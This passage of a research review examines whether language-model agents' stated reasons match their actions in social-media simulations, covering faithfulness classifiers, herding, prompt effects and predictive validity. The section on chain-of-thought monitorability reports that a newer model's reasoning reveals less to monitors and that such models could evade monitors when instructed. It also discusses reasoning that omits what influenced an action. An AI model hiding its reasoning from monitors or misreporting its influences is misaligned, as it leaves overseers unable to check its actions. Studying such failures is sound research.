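Whether a reason is judged to mention a cue can depend on the classifier. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 answers that hints had changed. A search for fixed phrases counted 74.4% of the explanations as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models for the cases without a matching phrase raised the figure to 82.6%. A single stricter model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% as faithful.

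The gap was widest for hints in which somebody suggested an answer. The panel method counted 97.3% of those explanations as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%, and their agreement was little better than chance (kappa 0.06). They differed mainly because a model can mention a suggestion without giving it as a reason for its answer. For example, an agent that writes "It has 2,000 likes, but I judge posts for myself" mentions popularity but denies its influence. If popularity changed the agent's action in the paired test, this explanation should not count as acknowledging that influence.

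The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the panel method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young's study reported 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. The higher figure doesn't show that the model improved, because the classifiers, prompts and model versions all differed.

Tests that alter the reasoning don't always agree with tests that check what the reasoning mentions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on another.

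The tests disagree largely because they measure different properties, not because faithfulness is too vague to measure. Some check whether a reader of the log would learn that popularity mattered, while others check whether the agent would have acted differently without its reasoning. The results can differ for the same action. A simulation study should therefore name the property it tested, publish its rules for counting a mention and report results from more than one classifier, since a single "faithfulness score" would hide these choices.

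Two studies suggest that close decisions deserve the most attention. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that stated reasoning tended to be less faithful when the model was less sure of its answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model leaned only weakly toward an answer. When it leaned strongly, it usually gave the same answer with or without reasoning. If the same pattern holds in social-media feeds, stated reasons will be least reliable for posts that an agent could easily have treated differently, and repeat runs can identify those posts.

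### Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues that reasoning can be useful without reporting every influence. It compares reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses to plan and keep track of intermediate steps. In METR's experiments, models could use clues to answer questions that were otherwise infeasible. METR (2025) reported in a later summary that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that use.

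This is a good argument for reading agents' plans. A persuader that works out which neighbours are undecided and what each one cares about probably needs to write some of that down. But a model doesn't need written steps to be swayed by a like count, a familiar name or the top position in a feed. METR's result covers these influences least, and they matter a great deal to researchers who study how content spreads. A reason written after the action, as in MOSAIC, can't have served as a scratchpad for it.

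The value of the scratchpad may also change as models improve. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, in September 2026. The Stack quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability" compared with earlier models, which means that Astra's reasoning reveals less than theirs did to someone checking it for misbehaviour. OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

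A simulated user has no such instruction, and liking a recipe isn't misbehaviour, so these results don't show that Astra would explain its likes less accurately than GPT-4o. But they make it unsafe to assume that a newer model's reasoning is more complete, so a team that changes the model behind its agents should rerun the paired test. With 100 posts and one repeat, the test takes only 300 replies.

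## Why stated reasons and actions come apart

A paired test can show that a like count changed an agent's action and that the agent's stated reason didn't mention the count. But likes are only one of several things that could make an agent's stated reason differ from its action. Liu and colleagues write that the root causes of the gap in MOSAIC "remain unclear", and suggest examining how they modelled the agents and how the agents influence one another.

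The table lists five explanations, the pattern each one predicts in a simulation's log, and the evidence from simulated social networks.

| Explanation | Pattern in the log | Evidence from simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a reason to suit an action it has already chosen | reasons nearly always fit, whatever the action | only the order of the fields in the reply |
| Training affects the wording and the choices differently | warm reasons for cautious actions | the pattern, but no test of the cause |
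| The persona affects the voice more than the choice | reasons differ between personas more than actions do | for the voice only |
| Likes, position or other agents' behaviour affect the action but not the reason | engagement follows the cue, while reasons cite the content | direct for actions, none for reasons |
| The list of actions, the wording of the prompt or chance changes the action | actions change between versions of a prompt, while each reason stays plausible | direct for actions, none for reasons |

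Social-media simulations provide direct evidence for the last two explanations, but those experiments measured actions, not reasons. The evidence for the other three comes mainly from questionnaires, conversations and market research.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. A high like count might lead an agent to share a post, and the model might then write a reason that fits the decision to share it.

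### Reasons written to suit the action

In MOSAIC, the model writes the action first, so it can choose a reason to fit. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that language-model agents generally explain their decisions this way, assembling the explanation afterward from familiar patterns of language. Training teaches a model to predict the next token, which it can do well without a connected set of beliefs that leads to its decisions. The researchers see a symptom of this in how most models answer when asked what they would think of surveillance if the community ran it. The models rephrase their earlier opinion instead of working out what the change implies.

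This position paper offers an argument rather than a measurement, and one step in the argument is weak. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can trace an agent's explanation back to its beliefs, but that doesn't show that the explanation isn't based on beliefs. GPT-4o may internally represent that garlic doesn't cure diabetes, and both the flag and the stated reason may depend on that representation.

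When an agent makes up a reason, it may take the wording from the content it is responding to. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, a language model read a description of a new product and gave reasons on behalf of survey respondents. It repeated the product's intended selling points, even for respondents who had rejected them. On a feed, the equivalent would be an agent that shares an article and gives its headline as the reason. A researcher could look for this by measuring how many words each reason shares with the post.

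If models write reasons to suit their actions, the two should rarely conflict, which is consistent with the close overall match between them in MOSAIC. But this explanation doesn't account for cases where a model flags a post and gives a reason that praises it, because a reason written to suit the flag would be unlikely to praise the post.

A researcher can test the explanation by changing the action before the model writes the reason. Suppose an agent flagged the garlic post. The researcher replaces "flag" with "like" in the unfinished reply and has the model continue. If the model now praises natural remedies as confidently as it previously warned about them, its reasons depend on the action it is given and reveal little about what led to the original choice. If it writes that the like was a mistake, its view of the post has not changed with the action. The researcher should also change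 some likes to flags, since one action may be easier to justify than the other.

### Warm words and cautious choices

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful, polite and careful. This could cause a mismatch between an agent's stated reasons and its actions if politeness mainly affects how it words its reasons and caution mainly affects what it does. The agent would then flag the garlic post out of caution but explain the flag warmly.

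That would only be a difference in tone. The stated reason and the action could conflict if the persona believed in miracle cures. The model might then write approvingly about the post, as the persona would, but not share it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that such training made their agents reluctant to share doubtful posts, and that agents pass over posts when they aren't confident the content is true. In earlier studies of people, false news spread faster than true news, but the agents favoured true news. The table shows the average likes and shares per post in the runs without fact-checking, calculated from Liu and colleagues' totals.

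| Model | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.69 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.59 | 0.76 |

The prompt for these runs can't explain the reluctance, because it included an instruction to "feel free" to engage with surprising information and share it. But the true and false posts probably also differed in subject. Liu and colleagues favoured popular, non-political articles when they collected true news, while the false stories came from NewsGuard's database of misinformation, which probably contains more politics. Agents that avoid politics would produce the same pattern. Writing a true and a false version of each story would remove this difference.

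The models also differed greatly in how often they engaged with posts. DeepSeek-V3 liked and shared true posts about 19 times as often as GPT-4o did, and it even engaged with false posts more than GPT-4o engaged with true ones. All three are commercial models with further training, so that training doesn't produce one standard level of caution.

The evidence on wording comes from conversations. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that simulated groups were persistently optimistic, and more polite and more alike than human groups. It also found that emotionally positive replies are favoured in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two datasets of human or automated preferences that developers use to train models further. Training is therefore a plausible but unproven source of the cheerful tone.

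In MOSAIC, 71% of the reasons agents gave for flagging posts were negative, with words such as "misinformation" and "harmful". If training makes agents' reasons warmer, the effect is much weaker when they flag a post than when they like one.

Training may also change what agents say and what they do in the same direction, so the two would still match. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation, describes agents that avoid conflict in both their dialogue and their actions. A simulation with such agents could be unrealistically peaceful even if every stated reason matched the action.

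In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some support for that possibility. They gave 200 people and 200 agents five stories about social conflicts, such as a friend not inviting them to a party. After each story, participants rated how they would feel, what they would want and what they would do. The agents gave fewer extreme answers than the people did. Their answers to different questions were also more closely related, with most correlations above 0.6. The correlation between threatening the other person and trying to hurt them reached 0.86.

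Zhang and colleagues attribute the agents' shortcomings to training that lacks "personalized emotional processing". Their experiment doesn't directly test this explanation, because it compares agents with people rather than a model before and after training. They also raised the agents' score for matching real Reddit users' stances from 0.626 to 0.745 out of 1 without retraining the model. They did this by giving the agents a social memory and having them interpret the situation, set a goal and evaluate possible responses. At least part of the problem therefore depends on how researchers set up the agents.

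Their results also do little to explain mismatches, because the agents' feelings, goals and intended actions fitted together more closely than people's did. But these were questionnaire answers, and an agent that rates its intentions consistently might still act differently on a feed.

A researcher could test the training explanation directly by running the same feeds with a model before and after its further training. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often release both versions. The early version may need several worked examples before it returns valid actions, and the finished version should receive the same examples. If the further training makes the stated reasons much warmer but hardly changes the actions, it could explain a gap in tone. The same comparison could show whether further training also causes the cautious play in Wang's poker experiment.

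### A persona's voice

A persona can describe both how someone talks and what they would do, but the model may follow only the description of how they talk. If so, a simulated teacher would mention her students and a simulated farmer his crops, but both would like and flag much the same posts. Their stated reasons would make these choices seem specific to each persona, even though the choices barely differed.

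*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a gap of this kind outside social media. Language models were given personas with particular personality traits, then completed personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. In statistical tests, the questionnaire answers reliably predicted whether a model had been given a persona, but behaviour mostly did not, since most of the results for behaviour were not significant. A non-significant result can hide a small effect, so the experiment is stronger evidence that personas affect self-descriptions than that they leave behaviour unchanged.

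The closest evidence from social media is about how agents write. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) simulated real users in the 2024 US political debate. Agents with little information about a user imitated that user poorly. With more of the user's history, they wrote posts that were more coherent but also more stereotyped. A longer persona could therefore make an agent's reasons sound more like a particular kind of person without making its choices more like the actual user's.

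Liu and colleagues compared the average numbers of likes, comments and shares from 204 people and their agents, but this doesn't show whether personas affected the agents' choices. Shuffling the survey answers so that each agent was compared with the wrong person would leave those averages unchanged. A better comparison would measure whether an agent's choices match those of its own human counterpart more often than those of a random participant.

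A researcher could show the same posts to agents with many different personas, then train one program to guess the persona from the agents' stated reasons and another to guess it from their actions. If the first program does well and the second does no better than chance, the persona affects the reasons more than the actions. A written reason usually carries more information than a single action, such as a like, so the second program needs many actions per agent. Otherwise it might fail only because it has too little data.

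### Likes, position and copying

Liu and colleagues suspect that their agents "simply copy the decisions of agents who act before them". The counts of stated motives couldn't reveal this, because Liu and colleagues name no category for popularity. Even if an agent honestly answered "Everyone is sharing this", its answer would have to be counted under another category.

Liu and colleagues base the suspicion on how unevenly engagement was distributed. For the 50 most popular users, the totals fit the curve 120 × rank^(−0.6) fairly well, which gives about 120 engagements for the top user and about 11 for the fiftieth. They note that 0.6 is below the exponents of 1.5 to 2.5 reported for real networks. But those exponents usually describe how common each level of popularity is, while 0.6 describes how popularity falls with rank. Converted to the usual scale, 0.6 becomes 1 + 1/0.6, or about 2.7,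 so the simulated network may resemble real ones more closely than the original comparison suggests.

Copying could produce such a curve, but so could unequal exposure to posts. In their main account of the simulation, Liu and colleagues write that engagement affects how visible posts are, but in the appendix they describe a feed that depends mainly on recency and whom an agent follows, rather than on likes or shares.

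If the feed promotes popular posts, agents may respond to a post's position in the feed rather than its number of likes. If the feed favours followed accounts, an account with many followers gets more engagement because more agents see its posts. An agent is copying others only if it responds to the number of likes or to another agent's visible reaction. All three mechanisms could produce the same engagement totals and the same stated reasons.

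In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues separated some of these effects with an experiment on song recommendations. They repeated Music Lab, a well-known study of people, with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate worlds:

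- in one world, agents saw no recommendation counts and the titles were in random order
- in eight worlds, agents saw the counts, but the order was still random
- in eight worlds, agents saw the counts and the most recommended songs came first

They measured how far the recommendations in each world moved from those of agents that saw no counts. If *p*ᵢ is song *i*'s share of recommendations in a world with counts, and *q*ᵢ is its share in the world without them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

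*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

Showing the counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. The average divergence was about nine times that in the human study when songs appeared in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first. This comparison is only rough, because people listened to and downloaded real songs while agents read lyrics. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o diverged more than twice as far as reasoning models.

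Early choices also had lasting effects. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted songs' later popularity better than the songs' appeal in the world without counts did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when songs appeared in random order, and for all 13 when popular songs appeared first. Comparing parallel worlds could also help check stated reasons. If different posts win in different runs of the same simulation, and agents praise the content of whichever post won, their praise can't fully explain its success.

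*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) suggests caution about evidence that agents copy each other. It re-examined an experiment in which each agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents had chosen each option. Advanced models identified the setup as a psychology experiment, which could have affected their answers. When agents discussed the question in a group instead, they copied each other much less, and in some versions not at all.

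This means results about like counts may not apply when agents learn others' opinions by reading comments. Agents may still copy others on a feed, which displays the explicit count that the group discussion removed.

Li and colleagues' experiment with the order of posts is direct evidence that cues affect agents' actions on a feed, and Peng and colleagues' results on popular posts also suggest this. Neither study reports agents' reasons for these actions. The evidence that agents would omit such cues from their stated reasons comes from the experiments with hints in exam questions.

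A researcher could separate copying from the effect of position by testing four versions of each feed, with like counts shown or hidden and posts sorted by popularity or at random. Hashemi and colleagues' worlds cover all but the version that sorts by popularity and hides the counts. Each agent would need to see the same set of posts in every version, so that differences in exposure couldn't affect the result.

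### Menus, wording and chance

An agent can only choose from the actions in its prompt. MOSAIC's printed prompt omits flags, so in the runs without community notes, an agent that objects to the garlic post can only comment or do nothing. Comments count as supportive by default, so if the agent comments, the limited list of actions makes its critical reason appear to contradict its action.

The wording around the list can matter just as much. *Should LLM Agents Decide in Social Simulations?* (Buitrago López, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2026) tested this in a simulated social network with 1,000 agents. It compared language models with a *finite-state machine*, a program that picks each action using fixed probabilities that depend on the agent's previous action and user type. For example, a "passive" user mostly reads, whatever it did last.

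Everything except the method of choosing actions stayed the same. Each method made 10,000 choices among reading, liking, sharing, replying, posting, following and unfollowing. Three language models each received three prompts:

- a short prompt with the agent's profile, its situation and definitions of the actions
- a longer prompt with rules about typical behaviour, such as that users normally read before reacting
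- a prompt with the state machine's own probabilities for that decision

Buitrago López and colleagues compared the resulting mix of actions with the state machine's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two mixes and *M* is their average, it equals

½ *D*(*P*, *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*, *M*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no actions in common. For comparison, a model that always took an action the state machine chose 5% of the time would score about 0.86.

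| Model | Short prompt | Rules | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.359 | 0.223 | 0.278 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.113 | 0.672 | 0.035 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.132 |

No prompt worked best for all three models. With the short prompt, LLaMA replied and posted far more than the state machine did. The rules made GPT-OSS follow other users most of the time, whatever type of user it was playing. The prompt described following as an ordinary action and warned against neglecting it, and GPT-OSS seems to have applied that advice far too strongly.

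The state machine isn't a record of how people behave, so a high score doesn't mean a model is unrealistic. A low score can also hide differences, because some cancel out when all users are counted together. With the probabilities, GPT-OSS scored 0.035 for all users together, but it averaged 0.087 when each type of user was compared separately.

The models returned only an action, so the experiment provides no data on their reasons. If GPT-OSS had explained its many follows, it would probably have mentioned shared interests or useful posts rather than a sentence in its prompt. Each reason could seem sensible even though changing the prompt would have removed most of the follows.

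Settings for random sampling can also change an agent's actions. Buitrago López and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and a cutoff (top-p) of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. Their paper gives an example in which the probabilities are 55% for reading, 20% for liking, 8% for sharing, 7% for replying, and 5% each for posting and following. Suppose a model answers immediately and its internal probabilities match these. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the agent will read 77% of the time, like 18% and share 5%. It will never reply, post or follow because of these two settings, which no agent could mention in its stated reason.

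MOSAIC's prompt may also have affected the reasons agents gave. Its example of a valid reply contains a like with the reason "This post contains valuable information" and a share with the reason "I want to spread this important news". Both reasons are positive, and the first closely resembles "information value", the most common motive for flags, so some agents may have imitated the example. This is less likely if flags came from a different prompt, which they may have. Running the same feeds with a negative example, a neutral one and none would show how much the example affects the stated reasons.

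### The Butterfly Effect audit

Even a change in layout can affect what agents do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed how a persona was presented but not the person it described. They tested models from four families, first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. Both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain more by betraying a cooperative partner.

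When two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds against each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain persona and 23.0% with a descriptive one. Personas can therefore strongly affect agents' choices, which limits the claim that they mainly affect agents' voice. But the size of this effect depended on the format, which a player explaining its betrayal would be unlikely to mention.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers presented the personas as bullet points in half of the paired runs and as prose in the other half.

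When the persona format changed, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of cases but the same target in only 55.1%. Some targets would probably have changed on a second run with the same format, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Prose personas did make agents interact with the other side more often, by about 5 percentage points, and opinions and connections became less closely aligned. The change in alignment was not statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek.

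Comparing only the type of action with the tone of the reason would miss this effect. An agent might reply to a supporter of a carbon tax in one run and to an opponent in another, and give a fitting reason both times. Researchers who test agents' stated reasons on a feed should therefore record which post the agent chose as well as what it did.

A researcher can detect such effects by adapting the paired test for like counts to change the order of the actions, the wording of the instructions or the format of the persona instead of the like count.

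Replaying single decisions may still mislead about how much a cause matters in a full simulation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the format of GPT-5.2's persona altered cooperation by 27 percentage points on average against opponents with fixed strategies, but by 75 points against another copy of GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller against another copy of itself than against fixed strategies. On a social network, one agent's action can change what others see, so a small effect on individual decisions may grow or fade as the agents respond to one another.

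## Whether stated beliefs and motives predict what agents do

An agent's stated motive can help predict its actions even if the motive doesn't influence them. Suppose an agent says, before it sees any posts, that it likes to share health news. If it then shares most of the health news in its feed, a researcher can use such statements to forecast behaviour. *Predictive validity* is how well stated beliefs or motives forecast actions that weren't used to infer them.

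Most of the reasons in a MOSAIC log don't meet that condition, because the agent writes each one after the action it explains. But a reason such as "I agree with this" could still predict, for example, whether the agent will like the next post that makes the same argument.

### Three levels of prediction

A statement can predict a single action (will this agent share this post?), one agent's behaviour over time (how often will it share health posts?) or the behaviour of a whole population (how many shares will health posts get?). A statement that predicts well at one of these levels may not predict well at another.

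Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, each see ten health posts. For each post, they first read only the headline and say whether they will share it. The table shows three hypothetical outcomes.

| Outcome | Ana: said / shared | Ben: said / shared | Total: said / shared | Single posts forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 10 / 10 | 8 of 20 |
| B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 12 of 20 |
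| C | 10 / 3 | 8 / 1 | 18 / 4 | 6 of 20 |

In outcome A, the statements predict the total exactly, even though Ana shares far less than she said and Ben far more. In outcome B, they predict both the total and how often each agent shares, but they are poor at predicting which posts. They are right for 12 of the 20 posts, while guessing that Ana shares everything and Ben shares nothing would be right for 16. In outcome C, Ana shares more than Ben, as the statements imply, so a measure based only on the order of the agents would count it as a success, but the predicted total is more than four times too high.

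### Beliefs about who trusts whom

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the Trust Game to test stated beliefs about populations and about individual agents. In this game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Three open-weight models played the first player, using 50 personas.

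Before the games, the researchers asked each model how it expected different kinds of people to behave. For example, they asked it to rank age groups from most to least trusting, or to estimate how many dollars each group would send. They then compared these rankings with the average amounts agents in each group sent. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table shows the median over nine attributes, such as age, education and political views.

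| Question to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by trust, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank groups by trust, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Estimate the dollars each group sends | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game didn't make the models' beliefs more accurate, and for two of them the median halved. Mannekote and colleagues also write that asking about dollars gave better rankings than asking about trust, but by their medians, Llama 3.1 8B did worst when it estimated dollars.

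These correlations are rough. If an attribute has only two values, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so chance alone would produce a perfect correlation of 1 half the time. If it has five values, each group contains about ten of the 50 personas, and one or two generous agents could change the order of the groups.

The models were also bad at estimating how much an attribute matters, measured by eta-squared, the share of the variation in the amounts sent that lies between groups. All three models ranked levels of openness, a personality trait, in the correct order. But when they estimated dollar amounts, their figures for openness's share were off by 0.54 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. This resembles outcome C, where the order is right but the size is wrong.

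Including the model's own beliefs in the agents' prompts made the two Llama models more consistent. The median correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but it fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. So a researcher who leaves a stated belief in an agent's prompt may change the behaviour that the belief is supposed to predict.

When the researchers supplied altered beliefs instead, the agents followed them poorly. Even when the altered beliefs stayed close to the original ranking (a correlation of 0.80), their correlation with the agents' behaviour was only −0.14 to 0.30.

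For individual agents, the researchers asked the model how much it would send in later rounds against an opponent that always returned $1, $3 or $5. The average absolute difference between the forecast and the amount sent generally grew as the model forecast further ahead, up to six rounds, though not for Llama 3.1 8B against the two more generous opponents. Comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as "send the same as last round", would show whether the model's statements help predict its later choices.

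### From a survey to a conversation

Conversations are closer to social media than sending money is. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) first surveyed agents separately about a topic, such as taxes or whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. Each agent rated its preference from 1 to 5 and answered nine yes/no questions that measured how open it was to changing its mind. The researchers then paired the agents for a conversation, and another language model scored their final agreement from 1 to 5.

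They derived six expectations from research on people and tested them on nine open-weight models with between 0.6 and 12 billion parameters.

| Expectation | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Agents with similar preferences agree more | 5 of 9 |
| More open pairs agree more | 7 of 9 |
| A firm-stance instruction brings similar agents together and drives opposed ones apart | 1 of 9 |
| A shared dislike unites agents as much as a shared liking | 0 of 9 |
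| The topic makes no difference when preferences are the same | 0 of 9 |
| Opposed pairs agree least when they are also the least open | 1 of 9 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the model examined most closely, average agreement fell from 3.76 when two agents had the same preference to 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. But pairs who both strongly disliked something scored only about 2.6, compared with 4.8 for pairs who both strongly liked it. The instruction to take a firm stance should also have lowered agreement between fully opposed agents, but it raised it by 0.20 points.

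Mooney and colleagues conclude that the agents are not behaviourally coherent, meaning that their conversations don't follow from their survey answers in the way theories of human behaviour predict. This standard is stricter than predictive validity. If pairs with a shared dislike reliably agree less, a researcher can use that pattern to forecast agreement. Both agents' preferences would then predict agreement better than the difference between them alone.

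Some failures could also come from the measurements. If two agents both argue against a tax, the judging model may mistake their opposition to the tax for disagreement with each other. The researchers gave the judge one scored example for each of the five levels, but this may not prevent the mistake. The test of whether the topic matters has a different weakness. A model passes only if the researchers find no significant difference, so with enough conversations, even a trivial difference would count as a failure. For Gemma 3 12B, however, the topic shifted agreement by up to 0.71 points, which isn't trivial.

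### One belief behind many answers

The most favourable evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026). Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, could account for the model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case.

The cases covered three questions, with 500 cases for each: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case, three prompts asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

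Smolin and Wilder call the model's belief *z*, a number between 0 and 1 that they can't observe and have to estimate from its answers. For decision *j*, the probability of a yes depends on *z* through

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The number β*ⱼ* must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Together, α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* determine how strong the belief has to be before the model says yes half the time.

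The same formula could describe how an agent flags posts. Suppose *z* is the agent's belief that a post is false, α = 2.2 and β = 2 (invented values). The agent would flag 10% of the posts it considers 10% likely to be false, 50% of those it considers 25% likely to be false, and 90% of those it considers 50% likely to be false. Its flags would be predictable from its beliefs even if it had said that it flags only posts that are at least 70% likely to be false.

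The researchers estimated α, β and the formula's other settings on one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the probability answers. They measured success with the concordance index, which takes pairs of cases with different answers and measures how often the prediction puts them in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, while weaker ones scored much lower.

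For the best models, a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This suggests that asking a capable model how likely something is can be a good way to forecast its related decisions.

Predicting a decision is different from checking that it follows instructions. Some prompts described the same choice in three ways. For instance, a bet that gains 2 points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't is worth taking, on average, when the event's probability is above 1/3. Other versions stated that threshold directly or described a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown, used nearly the same threshold each time. Weaker models often required a stronger belief to accept the bet, even though all three descriptions imply the same threshold.

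A stated probability may predict a decision only because both depend on the facts of the case. If a model gives older patients a higher probability of kidney disease and recommends screening them more often, a program given only patients' ages could predict some of the model's decisions, and adding the stated probabilities might not improve those predictions.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities and decisions separately after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case. The facts were identical, so the stated probabilities contained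 some information about the decisions that the case alone didn't.

### Attitudes, actions and reasons in simulated populations

A simulated population may resemble a human one in what its members say but not in what they do. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, February 2026) compared agents with people on 30 tests based on 15 published human studies. Four tests covered attitudes, 11 covered behaviour and 15 covered relationships such as correlations between questionnaires. The 12 models tested averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

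These scores, like Liu and colleagues' comparison with 204 people, measure how closely agents resemble people. They don't measure whether an agent that says it values privacy also protects its own data. Even the 15 tests of relationships mostly compare one set of questionnaire answers with another.

The behaviour scores are also less impressive than they look. Each of these tests compares how often agents take an action under two conditions, such as disclosing personal information on a casual website and on a formal one. If *r* is the ratio of the two rates and is at least 1, the score is

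50 + 50 × ln(*r*)/ln(100),

up to a maximum of 100. When the condition makes no difference, *r* = 1 and the score is 50. The average behaviour score with the simplest personas was 56. The formula, as printed, also doesn't include the size of the effect in people, so a simulation that greatly exaggerated a small human effect would score higher than one that matched it.

Changes that made behaviour more realistic sometimes made attitudes less realistic. Personas written for the specific situation gave the best behaviour scores (58.6) but the worst attitude scores (54.5). Personas that described general views on security and privacy scored 71.9 on attitudes. Asking agents to weigh costs and benefits raised behaviour scores by about 3 points on average and lowered attitude scores by about 2. A researcher who tunes agents until their survey answers look human therefore can't assume that the agents'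 actions have become more realistic too.

In a test of whether agents disclose sensitive information, the word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 stated reasons under the ordinary prompt and in 61 of 100 under the cost-benefit prompt. The number of agents that chose not to disclose rose much less, from 79 to 90. Someone who read only the reasons would probably have expected a bigger change in behaviour.

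### Motives for follows and unfollows

In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, a paper from the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research, Gu, Luo and colleagues studied how agents choose whom to follow and unfollow. They simulated networks of about 1,000 users, built from posts about COVID-19 vaccines, the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. From time to time, an agent reads its contacts' recent posts, unfollows one contact and follows a new account.

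Five language models explained their choices, and a program used keywords to sort the explanations into five kinds of motive: relationships, emotional tone, usefulness, moral values and the quality of information. The models differed in the motives they stated. For example, Mistral mentioned usefulness and moral values more, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini mentioned emotional tone more.

This analysis describes motives but doesn't test whether they predict anything. Gu and colleagues connect the motives to the networks each model produced, for example by linking Mistral's motives to its success at reproducing tightly knit groups. But with five models, five motives and several measures of a network, some motive will almost always seem to fit some result. A test would have to use motives from earlier decisions to forecast which accounts the same agent later follows or unfollows.

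The simulation's rules also limit how much an agent's motives can explain its actions. The program sets when an agent reconsiders its contacts, and it pairs each unfollow with a new follow to keep the number of connections constant. An agent therefore can't choose to shorten its feed, and it has to follow one of the suggested accounts and give a reason even if none of them appeals to it.

The researchers did collect data suited to a better test. They gave all five models the same sequence of decisions, so differences in the network couldn't affect the comparison. Pairs of models chose the same account to unfollow in 58–74% of cases but the same account to follow in only about 44–55%. In the simplest version, agents choose from five new accounts, so two models choosing at random would agree 20% of the time. Some accounts therefore seem attractive or unattractive to most models, and a forecast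 based only on the accounts' posts could be fairly accurate without any stated motives.

### Likes and dislikes

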